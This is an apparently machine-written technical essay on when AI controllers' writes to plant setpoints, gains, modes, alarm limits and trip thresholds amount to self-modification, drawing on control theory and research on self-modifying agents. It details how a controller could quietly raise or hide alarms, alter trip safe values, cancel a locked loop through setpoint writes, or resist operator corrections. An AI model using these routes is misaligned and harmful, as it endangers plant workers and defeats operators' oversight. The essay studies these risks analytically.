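# Setpoint, alarm-limit and tuning changes by AI controllers: when operating a plant becomes self-modification

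## The quantities that can be written in a plant control system

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps the temperatures, pressures and flows of an industrial plant near chosen values. Some plants now give part of this work to an AI controller, meaning a learned model or language-model agent whose outputs go into the control system without a person entering them. The controller acts by writing numbers. Even if its weights never change, some of those numbers stay in the system and determine how hard a valve responds, when an alarm sounds, or whether a shutdown can occur. Which of these writes only operate the plant, and which amount to the controller modifying itself through the equipment around it?

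### The feedback loop

The basic unit of process control is the feedback loop. A sensor measures some property of the process, and a controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or a drive to reduce the difference. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) describes the computer version as a repeating cycle in which the controller waits for the clock, reads the sensor, computes the output, sends it to the actuator, and updates its stored state.

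Most loops run some version of one rule. In a survey of boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong Province that Åström and Murray cite, 94.4% of the controllers were proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which compute

u(t) = K · [ e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) · ∫ e(τ) dτ ]

Here u is the controller's output, e is the error (setpoint minus measurement), K is the gain and Tᵢ is the integral time. The integral adds up the error from the start until now.

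The running example is a heated reactor. A PI loop holds it at 150 °C by adjusting a steam valve, with a gain of 2% valve opening per °C and an integral time of 10 minutes. Permitted setpoints range from 145 to 155 °C, a high alarm sounds at 160 °C, and a trip shuts off the steam at 170 °C. These numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the reading slips to 149 °C and stays there. The error is 1 °C, so the first term immediately opens the valve by 2 percentage points. The second term adds 0.2 points every minute. An integral time of 10 minutes means that, under a constant error, the second term takes ten minutes to contribute as much as the first. (In a working loop the extra steam would warm the reactor well before then.) Under proportional control alone, the valve stays away from its resting position only while some error remains, so a reactor that needs more steam than usual settles slightly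 below the setpoint. With the integral term, any constant error keeps the valve moving, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero.

Åström and Murray print a short program for a controller of this family. The program reads the setpoint from an input channel on every pass through its main loop, just as it reads the measurement. It computes coefficients from the gains before the loop starts and needs to recompute them only when somebody changes a parameter. The running integral belongs to neither group, because the program overwrites it on every pass. In the textbook, then, the setpoint is an input and the gains are part of the controller. It is less clear whether this division holds in an actual plant.

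### Layers above the loop

Plants use cascade control, in which one controller's output becomes another's setpoint. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006) describes a three-level case in which a composition controller moves the setpoint of a temperature controller, which moves the setpoint of a flow controller. The fast conventional controller at the bottom, which moves the valve, is the inner loop. It can correct a drop in supply pressure before the temperature drifts.

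The layers affect each other. MIT OpenCourseWare shows from the equations that the stability of a cascade depends on the settings of both controllers, and the usual advice is to tune the inner loop first, with the outer one switched to manual. Later changing the gain of the inner loop therefore also changes the process that the outer controller controls.

An AI controller that writes setpoints takes the place of the outer controller, and the inner controller does the same arithmetic whether the setpoint comes from a neural network or a person. It is not unusual for a machine to change setpoints. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) describes a chemical reactor in which an economic controller tracks how much of the cooling capacity is in use. Its target leaves 5% spare, and when the demand for cooling uses some of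 that reserve, the controller can lower the reactor's pressure setpoint, which has a slow but strong effect.

Large plants often have a model predictive controller above the PI loops. It contains a model of the process and uses it to forecast, for many possible sequences of moves, what the plant would do over the next minutes or hours. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost that breaks no constraint, carries out only the first move, and then repeats the whole calculation with fresh measurements. A simple cost looks like this:

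J = Σ [ q · (Tₖ − T_target)² + r · (Δuₖ)² ]

The sum runs over the future steps k, where Tₖ is the predicted temperature and Δuₖ is the change in the valve or setpoint at that step. The cost weights q and r set how much a degree of error matters relative to a unit of movement. The constraints are separate from the cost. For example, a valve cannot open beyond 100%, and an engineer may forbid predicted temperatures above some value. According to *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an itotinsider piece sponsored by an AI vendor, model-based controllers advised operators in the 1970s and 1980s and began to write values themselves only in the 1990s, within narrow bounds.

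### Alarms, interlocks and the safety system

An alarm compares a measurement with a stored number, the alarm limit. When the measurement crosses the limit, the control system only alerts the operator. An interlock, or trip, makes the same kind of comparison but stops or isolates equipment when its limit is crossed. In the reactor, the alarm limit is 160 °C and the interlock limit is 170 °C, so the operator has ten degrees in which to respond before the interlock shuts off the steam, regardless of what the operator does.

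Some interlocks run in the same control system as the loop. For hazards that could kill people, plants ordinarily add a separate safety system with its own sensor, logic computer and shut-off valve, so that one failure cannot disable both control and protection. If the reactor's 170 °C trip is in the ordinary control system, its threshold is one more stored number, but if the trip is in a separate safety system, the AI controller should not be able to change it, provided no maintenance link joins the two networks. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, write in joint guidance on AI in plants that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

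### Setpoint, gain and mode

A writable quantity is any stored value in the control system that the AI controller, or anyone else, can change while the plant runs. Rockwell Automation's reference page *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* lists more than a hundred configuration values for a single loop, all of them open to other programs.

The inner loop reads the setpoint on every pass, and so do some alarms. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for instruments that exchange values over a digital plant network, describes deviation alarms, which respond to the gap between setpoint and measurement. If the reactor's setpoint rises to 155 °C, a deviation alarm moves up with it, while the alarm at 160 °C stays where it was.

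How long a setpoint lasts depends on how it was written. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, a reference list for the same kind of network, describes a "remote cascade" mode in which a host computer must keep sending the setpoint. If no update arrives within a set time, the loop drops back to another mode. A setpoint that someone enters in ordinary automatic mode has no such timer and stays until the next write. It may also survive a power failure. Rockwell Automation, for example, lets the plant choose whether a loop restarts with its last values or with preset ones.

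The limits on the setpoint are stored numbers too, and they may not apply to every source of setpoint changes. NI lists an option that enforces the limits even when the setpoint comes from another block or a host computer. If an engineer has left that option off, the reactor's range of 145 to 155 °C could apply to the operator but not to the AI controller.

The PI formula uses the gain and integral time on every pass, and both keep their values until someone overwrites them. For one simulated process under proportional control, Åström and Murray report that gains of 1, 2 and 5 left steady errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 after the same unit step in the setpoint. The response also grew more oscillatory as the gain rose, and the system was unstable at a gain of 8. In the reactor, a write that raises the gain from 2 to 4 doubles the valve's first response to every later error, including errors that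 nobody anticipated when the gain was changed.

Such a write can be hard to notice. By default, the Rockwell Automation block makes gain changes "bumpless", so the valve does not jump when the gain changes and the difference shows up only at the next disturbance. Machines were also writing gains before the present wave of AI. In his lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) distinguishes tuning on demand, gain scheduling (which picks gains from a direct measurement of operating conditions) and continuous adaptation. He draws the adaptive controller as an ordinary feedback loop with a second loop that adjusts the first one's parameters.

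The mode determines which control law, or which person, moves the valve. In manual, a person sets the valve position directly and the PI formula is not used. In automatic, the formula moves the valve using a local setpoint, and in cascade the setpoint comes from another controller. Rosemount lists eight modes, including "remote output", in which a host computer sets the output and the setpoint has no effect. According to NI, using that mode on the block that drives the valve also bypasses the limits on the setpoint and on its rate of change. So writing to the mode can cancel the effect of several other numbers without changing them.

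A mode normally lasts until the next command, but the equipment can override it. For example, a Rosemount loop reverts to manual when its input signal is bad. Related commands determine who may write to the loop. In the Rockwell Automation block, a program can reserve the loop for programs, which locks the operator out until the program unlocks it or something with higher priority takes over. Control can also shift without a mode change. Selectors, which *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) treats at length, are logic elements that take the larger or smaller of several signals, so that a different measurement controls the valve when a constraint becomes active.

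### Output limits and cost weights

Output limits cap the valve position that the PI formula calculates. If someone caps the reactor's steam valve at 60% and the formula calculates 75%, the valve stops at 60%. Unless the controller has logic to hold the integral back, the loop then keeps accumulating error it cannot correct, which is known as windup, and overshoots once the process recovers. A cap stays in force until someone rewrites it, but it may not apply in every mode. The Rockwell Automation block, for example, skips its output limits in manual mode unless an engineer configures it otherwise.

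Cost weights have no counterpart in a PI loop. The predictive controller reads them each time it solves its problem, and they too persist until overwritten. Their effect on the plant is indirect. Let an optimiser above the reactor choose the setpoint T that minimises

q · (T − 150)² + c · T

where the second term stands for the cost of steam. Setting the derivative to zero gives T = 150 − c/(2q). With c = 4 and q = 1 the optimiser chooses 148 °C. Halve q and it chooses 146 °C. Halve q again and the formula gives 142 °C, at which point the lower limit of 145 °C takes over. Nobody has written a setpoint at any stage, yet the setpoint has moved, and the new weight will go on shaping every setpoint the optimiser produces.

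### Alarm limits and deadbands

The alarm logic uses the alarm limit to determine when to alert the operator, who learns of a problem only once the limit is crossed. A limit stays in force until someone changes it. Raising the reactor's high alarm from 160 to 168 °C leaves the temperature unchanged but cuts the operator's margin before the trip from ten degrees to two.

An alarm can be silenced without changing its limit. In the Rosemount scheme each alarm has a priority from 0 to 15, and the system recognises a priority 1 alarm without reporting it to the operator. Changing the priority to 1 therefore hides the alarm from the operator, while the engineer's screen still shows a limit of 160 °C. In the Rockwell Automation block the deviation limits start at 1.5 × 10³⁸, so in practice those alarms cannot go off until somebody enters a sensible value. Each deviation alarm also has a single bit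 that switches detection off.

A deadband is how far a signal must move before the system registers a change. Alarms and control loops can each have one, and it stays in force until someone rewrites it. An alarm deadband stops an alarm from flickering when the measurement hovers around the limit. With a deadband of 2 °C, an alarm that came on at 160 °C clears at 158 °C. With a deadband of 15 °C, it would stay on through normal operation at 150 °C, and a second excursion would bring no new alarm. A control deadband keeps the valve still when the measurement is close to the setpoint. If the setpoint is 150 °C and the deadband is 0.5 °C, the valve does not move at a reading of 149.6 °C.

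### Sensor range, offset and filter

The numbers that turn a raw signal into a temperature come before everything else. The sensor range maps the signal onto a scale:

reading = low end + (signal in percent / 100) × (high end − low end)

The offset is a constant that corrects a known error in the instrument. The filter smooths the result, and its time constant is the time a reading takes to cover 63% of a sudden change. The Rosemount input block converts the signal, filters it, and then checks it against the alarm limits. These settings therefore affect the value received by the controller, the alarm, the operator's display and any AI controller that reads from the same source. They don't affect a trip that has its own sensor. Range, offset and filter time are calibration data, which people expect to leave alone for months or years, so a wrong value may stay in place for a long time.

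### Trip thresholds and bypasses

The interlock logic or the separate safety system reads the trip threshold, which stays the same until someone with access changes it. The response to a trip is also configurable. When an interlock trips a Rockwell Automation loop, the loop by default sends its output to a configured safe value, which is writable. In the reactor, that value would be 0%, which closes the steam valve. If someone had changed it to 60%, the trip would still occur at 170 °C and the trip alarm would still sound, but the loop would hold the steam valve more than half open.

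A bypass disables a protection but leaves its threshold in place. Plants need bypasses for testing and repair. Rockwell Automation divides interlocks into bypassable and non-bypassable ones, and one configuration bit makes its override mode ignore all the bypassable ones. In the NI list, "bypass" has a different meaning. A bypassed PID block stops calculating and sends its setpoint, as a percentage of scale, straight to the output. On a scale of 0 to 200 °C, the reactor's setpoint of 150 °C would open the valve to 75%, regardless of the actual temperature. Either kind of bypass lasts until someone removes it, unless the plant has added a timer.

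### What makes a write last

Much of this persistence is a design choice. The instruments in the NI list save a user's changes to non-volatile parameters as soon as they arrive over the network, and an AI controller writing over the same network would presumably count as a user. The list also includes a software lock against changes to configuration values and a stronger lock that depends on a physical switch on the back of the device. Another setting describes who has permission to change what, but it is meant for the host's software, and the device does not enforce it. Rosemount instruments keep a counter that goes up with every change to a block's static values, so these changes leave at least a trace.

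Rosemount's designers decided that one setting was too dangerous to make persistent. The simulation feature in Rosemount instruments replaces the real measurement with a number that someone has typed in. It works only if a person has set a jumper on the device itself, and someone has to set the jumper again after every power interruption.

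## Definitions: when a written value counts as a change of policy

Machine learning researchers ask whether an agent has changed its policy, meaning the rule by which a controller turns what it has observed into its next action. Control engineers similarly ask whether a controller is adaptive. A lasting influence on the reactor's steam valve is not enough to make a written value a change of policy. A stored gain affects every later movement of the valve, but so does the running integral, which the PI program overwrites on each pass, and few engineers would say that a PI loop modifies itself.

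### Actions that name the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, start from the usual picture of an agent and an environment taking turns. At step t the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. All the actions and percepts so far make up the history, and a policy is a function that takes a history and returns an action. To allow for self-modification, they turn each action into a pair:

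aₜ = (wₜ, pₜ₊₁)

Here wₜ is the world action, such as moving a valve, and pₜ₊₁ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A fixed lookup converts names into policies. An agent leaves itself unchanged by naming its current policy again. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had already used a similar function, which maps a history to an action and a next policy.

In the reactor example, the AI controller and the PI loop below it can be treated as one agent whose world action is a valve movement. If the AI controller may choose among gains of 1, 2 and 4, the list has three names, one for each version of the loop. If an engineer locks the gain at 2, only one name remains, so every action includes the same name and the agent is an ordinary one that cannot change its policy. In a plant, access rights serve as the list of names.

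Everitt and colleagues add a remark that narrows the definition considerably. In Q-learning, a standard learning method, an agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After every step it shifts one entry towards the outcome it has just seen, and it usually takes the action with the highest entry. If such an agent runs the reactor, it might respond to a reading of 152 °C on Monday by leaving the valve alone, and to the same reading on Friday, after several bad outcomes, by closing the valve 3 points. The map from the present reading to the action has changed, but the policy in the formal sense has not. Anyone with the starting table, the update rule and the full log could calculate Friday's table, so one function from history to action covers both days.

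The argument can go further than they take it, to an agent that does name new policies. Its first policy and its lookup are fixed, and the policies in the model are deterministic, so anyone with the log can work out which policy it named at each step and what that policy then did. A single function from history to world action therefore reproduces this run as well. Whether the definition counts something as a change of policy depends on which part of the action the modeller has labelled "next policy", which an observer could not recognise from the agent's behaviour.

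### When the option to self-modify is harmless

In a second model, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the future scores, multiplying each by γ (slightly below 1) once for every step of delay. Whether this option does harm depends on how the agent values a plan, particularly which utility function it uses to score the future and which policy it expects to be following then.

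Suppose a reactor's controller scores 1 for every minute without a high-temperature alarm and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a future with no alarms is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The controller computes the score itself by comparing the temperature with a stored alarm limit, which it has permission to write. Suppose that with the limit at 160 °C, it can keep at most 95% of minutes free of alarms, which is worth 95. What happens when it considers raising the limit to 1,000 °C?

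Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it scores each future minute with the utility function it will have by then. Under the new limit no minute contains an alarm, so a hedonistic controller values the write at 100 and makes it. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent.

An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on acting. It calculates a score of 95 with or without the write. Because the scores are equal, the controller may disable its own alarm by accident.

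A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the modified controller will be the one acting. That controller has no reason to cool the reactor. If it would let the temperature pass 160 °C in 40% of minutes, the write is worth 60 by the present score, and the agent declines it. The main theorem generalises this. If the first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy the agent later adopts acts just as well by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function.

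This result does not carry straight over to a plant, because the example assumed that the controller does its own comparison with the alarm limit. Alarm logic normally runs in the control system, which would pass the AI controller a count of alarms. The count is then a percept, and the utility function (one point for a minute with a count of zero) is the same before and after the write. In this version, a realistic controller raises the limit because fewer alarms really will arrive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem does not cover an agent that alters the program supplying its percepts. Whether the theorem covers a change to the alarm limit therefore depends on which computer does the comparison, and the case it does not cover is probably the more common one.

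Other assumptions are also hard to satisfy. The theorem requires that percepts do not depend on the modification, but a higher alarm limit changes when the operator steps in, and therefore what the controller later observes. Hibbard's earlier proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program, whereas operators and other software can write most of the numbers discussed here. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own actions lead to, so a later policy may act badly in a state the agent would never have entered. An operator who takes over in manual could put the plant in such a state.

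The theorem also requires a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this by letting the agent's initial choice fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. They show that the loss, measured from a later step t, can reach

min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

For the reactor, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (an error of 1% of the maximum), the bound is 2.7 at step 100 and 20 at step 300. It reaches the full 100 by step 460, which is less than eight hours with one-minute steps. The bound grows because of discounting. A large loss far in the future counts for little in today's sum, so a policy that leads to it can still look nearly optimal today, but when the loss arrives, it is no longer discounted. This is a worst case, but Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to it. They also find that the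 loss does not grow over time in a perfect optimiser whose only flaw is a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor.

Everitt and colleagues point out that even the well-behaved agent has a drawback. If the designers specified the original utility function wrongly and want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. For example, if an engineer wants to score the reactor's controller against 155 °C instead of 160 °C, that change counts as a loss under the controller's present score.

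### The same puzzle in control engineering

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea of adaptive control to a 1957 paper that defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. This implies that a non-adaptive system has fixed parameters. Many rival definitions followed within a few years, differing over what adapts, in response to what, how quickly, and from whose viewpoint.

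At a conference in 1996, the control theorist George Zames defined an adaptive controller as one that relies on information it gathers in operation as well as information available beforehand. Dumont and Huzmezan repeat this definition in *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*. Read literally, it makes the integral term of a PI loop adaptive, because the integral is computed entirely from past measurements. Dumont and Huzmezan prefer a narrower definition, in which an adaptive controller has a fixed structure and a mechanism that adjusts its parameters using information gathered in operation. Applying this definition requires a way to tell parameters from other stored numbers.

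A short derivation shows why this is difficult. Take the proportional part of the reactor's loop, and let g be the program by which the AI controller picks the next gain:

uₜ = Kₜ · eₜ

Kₜ₊₁ = g(Kₜ, eₜ)

When the AI controller leaves the gain alone, g simply returns Kₜ. The running integral follows a rule of the same form:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + eₜ · Δt

Both K and I are stored numbers that a fixed program updates from the previous value and the latest error. Collect them into one state, x = (I, K). The controller becomes

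uₜ = f(xₜ, eₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = G(xₜ, eₜ)

and neither f nor G ever changes. A controller with a writable gain is therefore the same thing as a fixed controller with one more state. If the AI controller remembers more than the last gain and the last error, its memory adds further entries to x and the argument goes through as before.

Åström uses this equivalence in a 1985 paper on adaptive control, where he treats an unknown constant as a state whose rate of change is zero. The optimal regulator he derives from probability theory makes no distinction between parameters and other states. Ordinary adaptive regulators separate them because their designers assume that the parameters change slowly.

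He also simulates a curious regulator devised by the mathematician Roger Nussbaum, for a process whose gain has an unknown sign. It consists of two fixed lines:

u = θ² cos θ · y

dθ/dt = y²

As θ grows, the factor θ² cos θ changes in size and alternates between positive and negative. In Åström's simulation, the regulator starts with a gain of the wrong sign, which drives the process away from its target, and then recovers. The regulator can accurately be called either a controller that rewrites its own gain or a fixed nonlinear controller.

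*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) similarly ranks the components of a machine-learning model by how often they update. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it places attention at one extreme, because attention responds to every new input, and the feedforward weights at the other, because they stay fixed after training. A plant's stored numbers would fall along the same scale. The integral changes several times a second, a gain may go months without a change, and a sensor range may last for years.

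Still, the equivalence leaves out two differences that matter in a plant. One is that the integral adds to the valve position, while the gain multiplies the error. An extra 5 points in the integral opens the valve 5 points further, whatever the error is. Raising the gain from 2 to 4 adds 2 points when the error is 1 °C and 20 points when it is 10 °C. A gain write therefore has the most effect in big disturbances, which people have had the least chance to observe.

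The derivation also leaves out where the numbers are stored. It treats the AI controller and the loop as one machine that runs g forever, but g runs on the AI controller's computer and K is stored in the control system. If an operator disconnects the AI controller, g stops and K keeps its last value, so the operator gets back a loop that still has the AI controller's tuning.

### Whether "self-modification" is the right word

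Several arguments support the position that all these writes are ordinary actions and that calling them "self-modification" uses the word too broadly. In 1958 engineers introduced the "MIT rule", an outer loop that continuously adjusts a parameter of an inner loop to reduce the tracking error, and called this adaptation. A gain write leaves the AI controller's weights unchanged, and the derivation above shows that a fixed program can account for the whole sequence of gains. If a change in any stored number counts, every controller with a memory modifies itself, so the word no longer excludes anything.

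A theorem in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) makes this worry precise. Any agent can be described as switching among a set of simpler agents, and infinitely many such sets will do. Whether the agent "keeps learning" depends on which set one picks. In one of the paper's experiments, a Q-learning agent faces an environment that switches at random among ten decision problems, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each step. An agent with a constant learning rate earns more reward than one whose learning rate shrinks to zero. The constant-rate agent never stops switching relative to the set of fixed policies that its table can express, although it never changes its policy in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.

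Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to the boundary between an agent and its environment. They quote the systems theorist Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and note that one can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. For the reactor, if the boundary encloses only the AI controller, the gain is part of the environment and writing it is an action like any other, but if the boundary also includes the PI loop, the same write changes the agent.

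*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on the observer's perspective, when it should be a property of the system. The objection has force for anyone who wants to know what an agent really is, but a plant engineer doesn't need to answer that question. Once the boundary is set for a stated purpose, the engineer can measure the rest by feeding the same later readings to everything inside it, once with the write in place and once without, and checking whether anything responds differently.

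Abel and colleagues also answer the charge of emptiness in their 2023 paper. The mathematics allows any set of simpler agents, but they argue that in practice designers fix the set when they choose, for example, the architecture of a neural network. A plant arguably has a natural set too, namely the control settings whose behaviour engineers have checked and accepted. If they have tested and accepted gains from 1.5 to 3 on the reactor, a write that changes the gain from 2 to 2.5 keeps the controller within that set, while a write that changes it to 4 takes the controller outside it.

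The opposing position is that only the later effect matters, however it comes about. Everitt and colleagues give examples well beyond changes to source code, including a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. This counts because the rover's later policy is different. Tětek and colleagues also include indirect means, such as influencing the operator or exploiting the environment. They concede that self-modification may be impossible to define for an agent embedded in the world it treats as its environment.

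Current usage in machine learning is at least as loose. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which deals with image models, applies "self-modifying" to memories that change while the model runs, some of which govern its learning rate and how much it retains. Without constraints, this update ran into a stability barrier, and the remedy was to control the size of each step. Control engineers had faced the same engineering problem under another name. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the MIT rule could make a system unstable when the parameter adjustment lagged too far behind the error.

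The sceptics seem to be right about the mathematics, and their opponents right about what a plant has to check. A qualified term can respect both. Functional self-modification is a write by a controller that changes its own later behaviour, perception or constraints while its weights and code stay the same. The term does not imply intent, and it does not imply harm. An AI controller that switches between two approved gains modifies itself in this sense, and there may be nothing wrong with that. (Everitt and colleagues deliberately avoid penalising every self-modification, since some are useful.)

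### Six things a write can alter

If the later effect is what counts, it makes sense to sort writes by what they affect.

| What the write alters | Example in the reactor | What differs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Steam valve from 40% to 45% in manual | The state of the process |
| The control rule | Gain from 2 to 4, or a change of mode | How the valve responds to a given reading |
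| The objective | Weight on temperature error halved | Which plan an optimiser ranks best |
| The perception | Sensor offset changed by 3 °C | The reading that the controller receives |
| The constraints | Trip threshold from 170 to 175 °C | What can stop the process or limit the controller |
| People's attention | High alarm from 160 to 168 °C | When the operator steps in |

Moving a valve is the clearest case of an ordinary action, because it changes the temperature but not how the controller would respond to any given temperature. A setpoint is harder to classify as either an action or part of the control rule, because the PI formula uses it on every pass, just as it uses the gain.

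Among changes to the control rule, a mode change comes closest to the formal model. The mode setting holds a name, such as "automatic" or "manual", and the device looks up the rule for moving the valve that goes with that name. In an automatic tuner Åström describes, tuning mode replaces the usual formula with a relay that flips the valve between two positions, which makes the process oscillate. If the relay moves the reactor's valve 5 points either way and the temperature swings by 1 °C either way, the process gain at that frequency is about π · 1/(4 · 5) = 0.157 °C per point. The loop would therefore oscillate without the relay at a controller gain of about 1/0.157, or 6.4. The tuner uses this figure to calculate new settings and then returns to automatic, so a single write to the mode suspends one control law and leaves another with different gains in its place.

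Changes to the objective can amount to the same thing. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, set out the linear quadratic regulator, a classic controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control moves. Its optimal policy is plain proportional feedback, and the cost weights determine the gain. In the simplest case the next error equals the present error plus the control move, apart from random disturbances. Let q be the weight on error and r the weight on movement. The optimal gain is then

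k = P/(P + r), where P = [ q + √(q² + 4qr) ] / 2

With q = r = 1, the gain is 0.62. Raising r to 4 penalizes movement more and lowers the gain to 0.39. Multiplying both original weights by ten leaves the gain at 0.62, because only their ratio matters. A log of changed weights could therefore include two large edits that together had no effect and one smaller edit that retuned the controller.

Locking the gains gives little protection if the weights stay writable. Everitt and colleagues show that, for an ordinary agent, every policy is optimal under some utility function, so an agent that can rewrite its objective can reach any policy. A plant's optimiser has only a handful of weights, so changing them can reach fewer policies. If the AI controller scores its own plans with the weights it can write, the hedonistic failure becomes possible. If only a lower-level optimiser uses the weights,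 the AI controller is changing that program's objective, not its own.

A change to perception alters the inputs to the rule and the objective, but not the rule or the objective themselves. One example is the "delusion box" that Hibbard discusses, which lets an agent manipulate its own observations.

The formal models hold the set of world actions fixed, so they cannot represent changes to the constraints. An AI controller that widens its permitted setpoint range from 145–155 °C to 140–160 °C can later take actions that were unavailable before. One that grants itself access to a locked gain adds to the list of policies available to it. Changes to trip thresholds are harder to detect. If the controller raises a threshold from 170 to 175 °C, the plant may run for months exactly as it would have otherwise, because the change has an effect only if the temperature passes 170 °C. Comparing the plant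 with and without the write will miss this unless the comparison includes readings that rarely occur.

The comparison also misses changes to alarm limits, but for a different reason. The PI formula does not use these limits, so after the write the valve responds to every reading as before, but the operator responds differently. Everitt and colleagues leave out the possibility that someone else changes the agent back. In a plant, that person's corrections help determine how the controller will behave next week, and alarms are one of the main ways to learn that a correction is needed. A controller that treats corrections as losses, as the realistic agent does, would in principle gain from an alarm that sounds less often. An alarm limit can also belong in more than one row. If the AI controller's score depends on the limit, raising it to 168 °C changes the controller's objective as well as when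 the operator is alerted.

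## Theory of setpoints: whether frequent rewriting makes a new control law

An operator who enters a setpoint of 152 °C once a shift is operating the reactor without changing its controller. It is less clear whether the same is true of an AI controller that enters a new setpoint every second, choosing each one after reading the latest temperature. Simple algebra shows that, without further restrictions, the AI can put the steam valve in any position through its choice of setpoint.

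### Cancelling a proportional loop

Take the proportional term alone, and measure the valve position u from its resting point:

u = K · (r − y)

Here r is the setpoint and y is the measured temperature. If the AI controller wants the valve at some position v, it writes

r = y + v/K

and the loop computes u = K · (y + v/K − y) = v. The temperature has dropped out.

Suppose the reactor reads 151 °C and the engineers intended a setpoint of 150 °C. With a gain of 2, the loop would close the valve by 2 percentage points. An AI controller that wants the valve 6 points further open writes a setpoint of 154 °C instead. If the reading rises to 151.1 °C a second later, the controller writes 154.1 °C and the valve stays where it is. The controller can choose the valve position by any rule, including one that adds steam to a reactor that is already too hot. The inner loop still runs, but it now only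 converts setpoints into valve positions.

Larsson and Skogestad (1998), in *Limitations imposed by lower layer control configurations*, reached the same result for linear controllers in general. They found that a badly designed lower layer cannot limit what the layer above it can achieve, provided that the upper layer can read the inner loop's measurement, write its setpoint, and invert the inner controller without creating a hidden instability. They call this conclusion "rather trivial but nevertheless important".

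Read access matters as much as write access. Larsson and Skogestad show that an upper layer without the inner measurement can still shape how the plant responds to that layer's commands, but cannot change how the inner loop corrects disturbances. An AI controller that received only an hourly laboratory analysis of the product could not cancel the reactor's temperature loop, because it would not know the temperature to add to v/K.

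### Adding the integral term

The full PI formula is u = K · (e + I/Tᵢ), where I is the running integral of the error. To get the valve to v, the AI controller now writes

r = y + v/K − I/Tᵢ

This also determines what the integral does next, since the integral grows at the rate of the error:

dI/dt = r − y = v/K − I/Tᵢ

If v stays constant, I approaches Tᵢ · v/K and the gap between setpoint and measurement shrinks towards zero. To hold the valve 6 points open when the integral starts at zero, the AI controller first writes a setpoint 3 °C above the measured temperature. The gap it needs falls to 1.1 °C after ten minutes and 0.15 °C after half an hour. By then the integral is holding the valve open, and the AI controller only has to keep writing the current temperature as the setpoint.

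The loop is then effectively in manual mode, although nothing has changed the mode setting. The valve stays put whatever the temperature does, because the error is zero on every pass, and a deviation alarm does not trigger for the same reason.

The integral makes the trick more sensitive to measurement differences. Suppose the AI controller keeps its own copy of I, and the loop's reading is 0.1 °C higher than the one the AI controller receives. The real integral then falls behind the copy by 0.1 °C every minute, and the valve slowly closes by 0.02 points a minute, or 1.2 points an hour. An AI controller that can read the actual valve position can calculate the true integral and avoid this drift.

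Commercial controllers complicate the formula further. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list setpoint weighting, rate limits and protection against windup among what a working controller must include. Setpoint weighting multiplies the setpoint in the proportional term by a factor between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0, a new setpoint moves the valve only through the integral term, so it cannot make the valve jump.

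### Imitating a different gain

An AI controller need not cancel the loop completely. Let it move the setpoint in proportion to the temperature's distance from 150 °C:

r = 150 + a · (y − 150)

The error is then r − y = (1 − a) · (150 − y). The PI formula receives the ordinary error multiplied by (1 − a), so the loop behaves as if its gain were K · (1 − a) and its setpoint were fixed at 150 °C.

| a | Setpoint written at a reading of 152 °C | Error | Effective gain |
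|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 °C | −2 °C | 2 |
| −1 | 148 °C | −4 °C | 4 |
| 0.5 | 151 °C | −1 °C | 1 |
| 1 | 152 °C | 0 °C | 0 (the valve stays still) |
| 2 | 154 °C | +2 °C | −2 (the valve drives the temperature away from 150 °C) |

Even if an engineer locks the gain at 2, the reactor can therefore behave as though the gain were 4. Unlike a gain written to the controller, the imitated gain lasts only while new setpoints keep arriving. If one fails to arrive, the loop returns to its own tuning and works towards the last setpoint it received.

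### What a permitted band and a rate limit prevent

So far the AI controller could write any setpoint, but the reactor's permitted range limits it to setpoints from 145 to 155 °C. At a reading of 150 °C, the error can therefore be at most 5 °C either way, so with a gain of 2 the AI controller can immediately move the valve by up to about 10 percentage points in either direction. Raising the gain to 4 doubles this to 20 points, so one gain write enlarges the effect of every later setpoint write.

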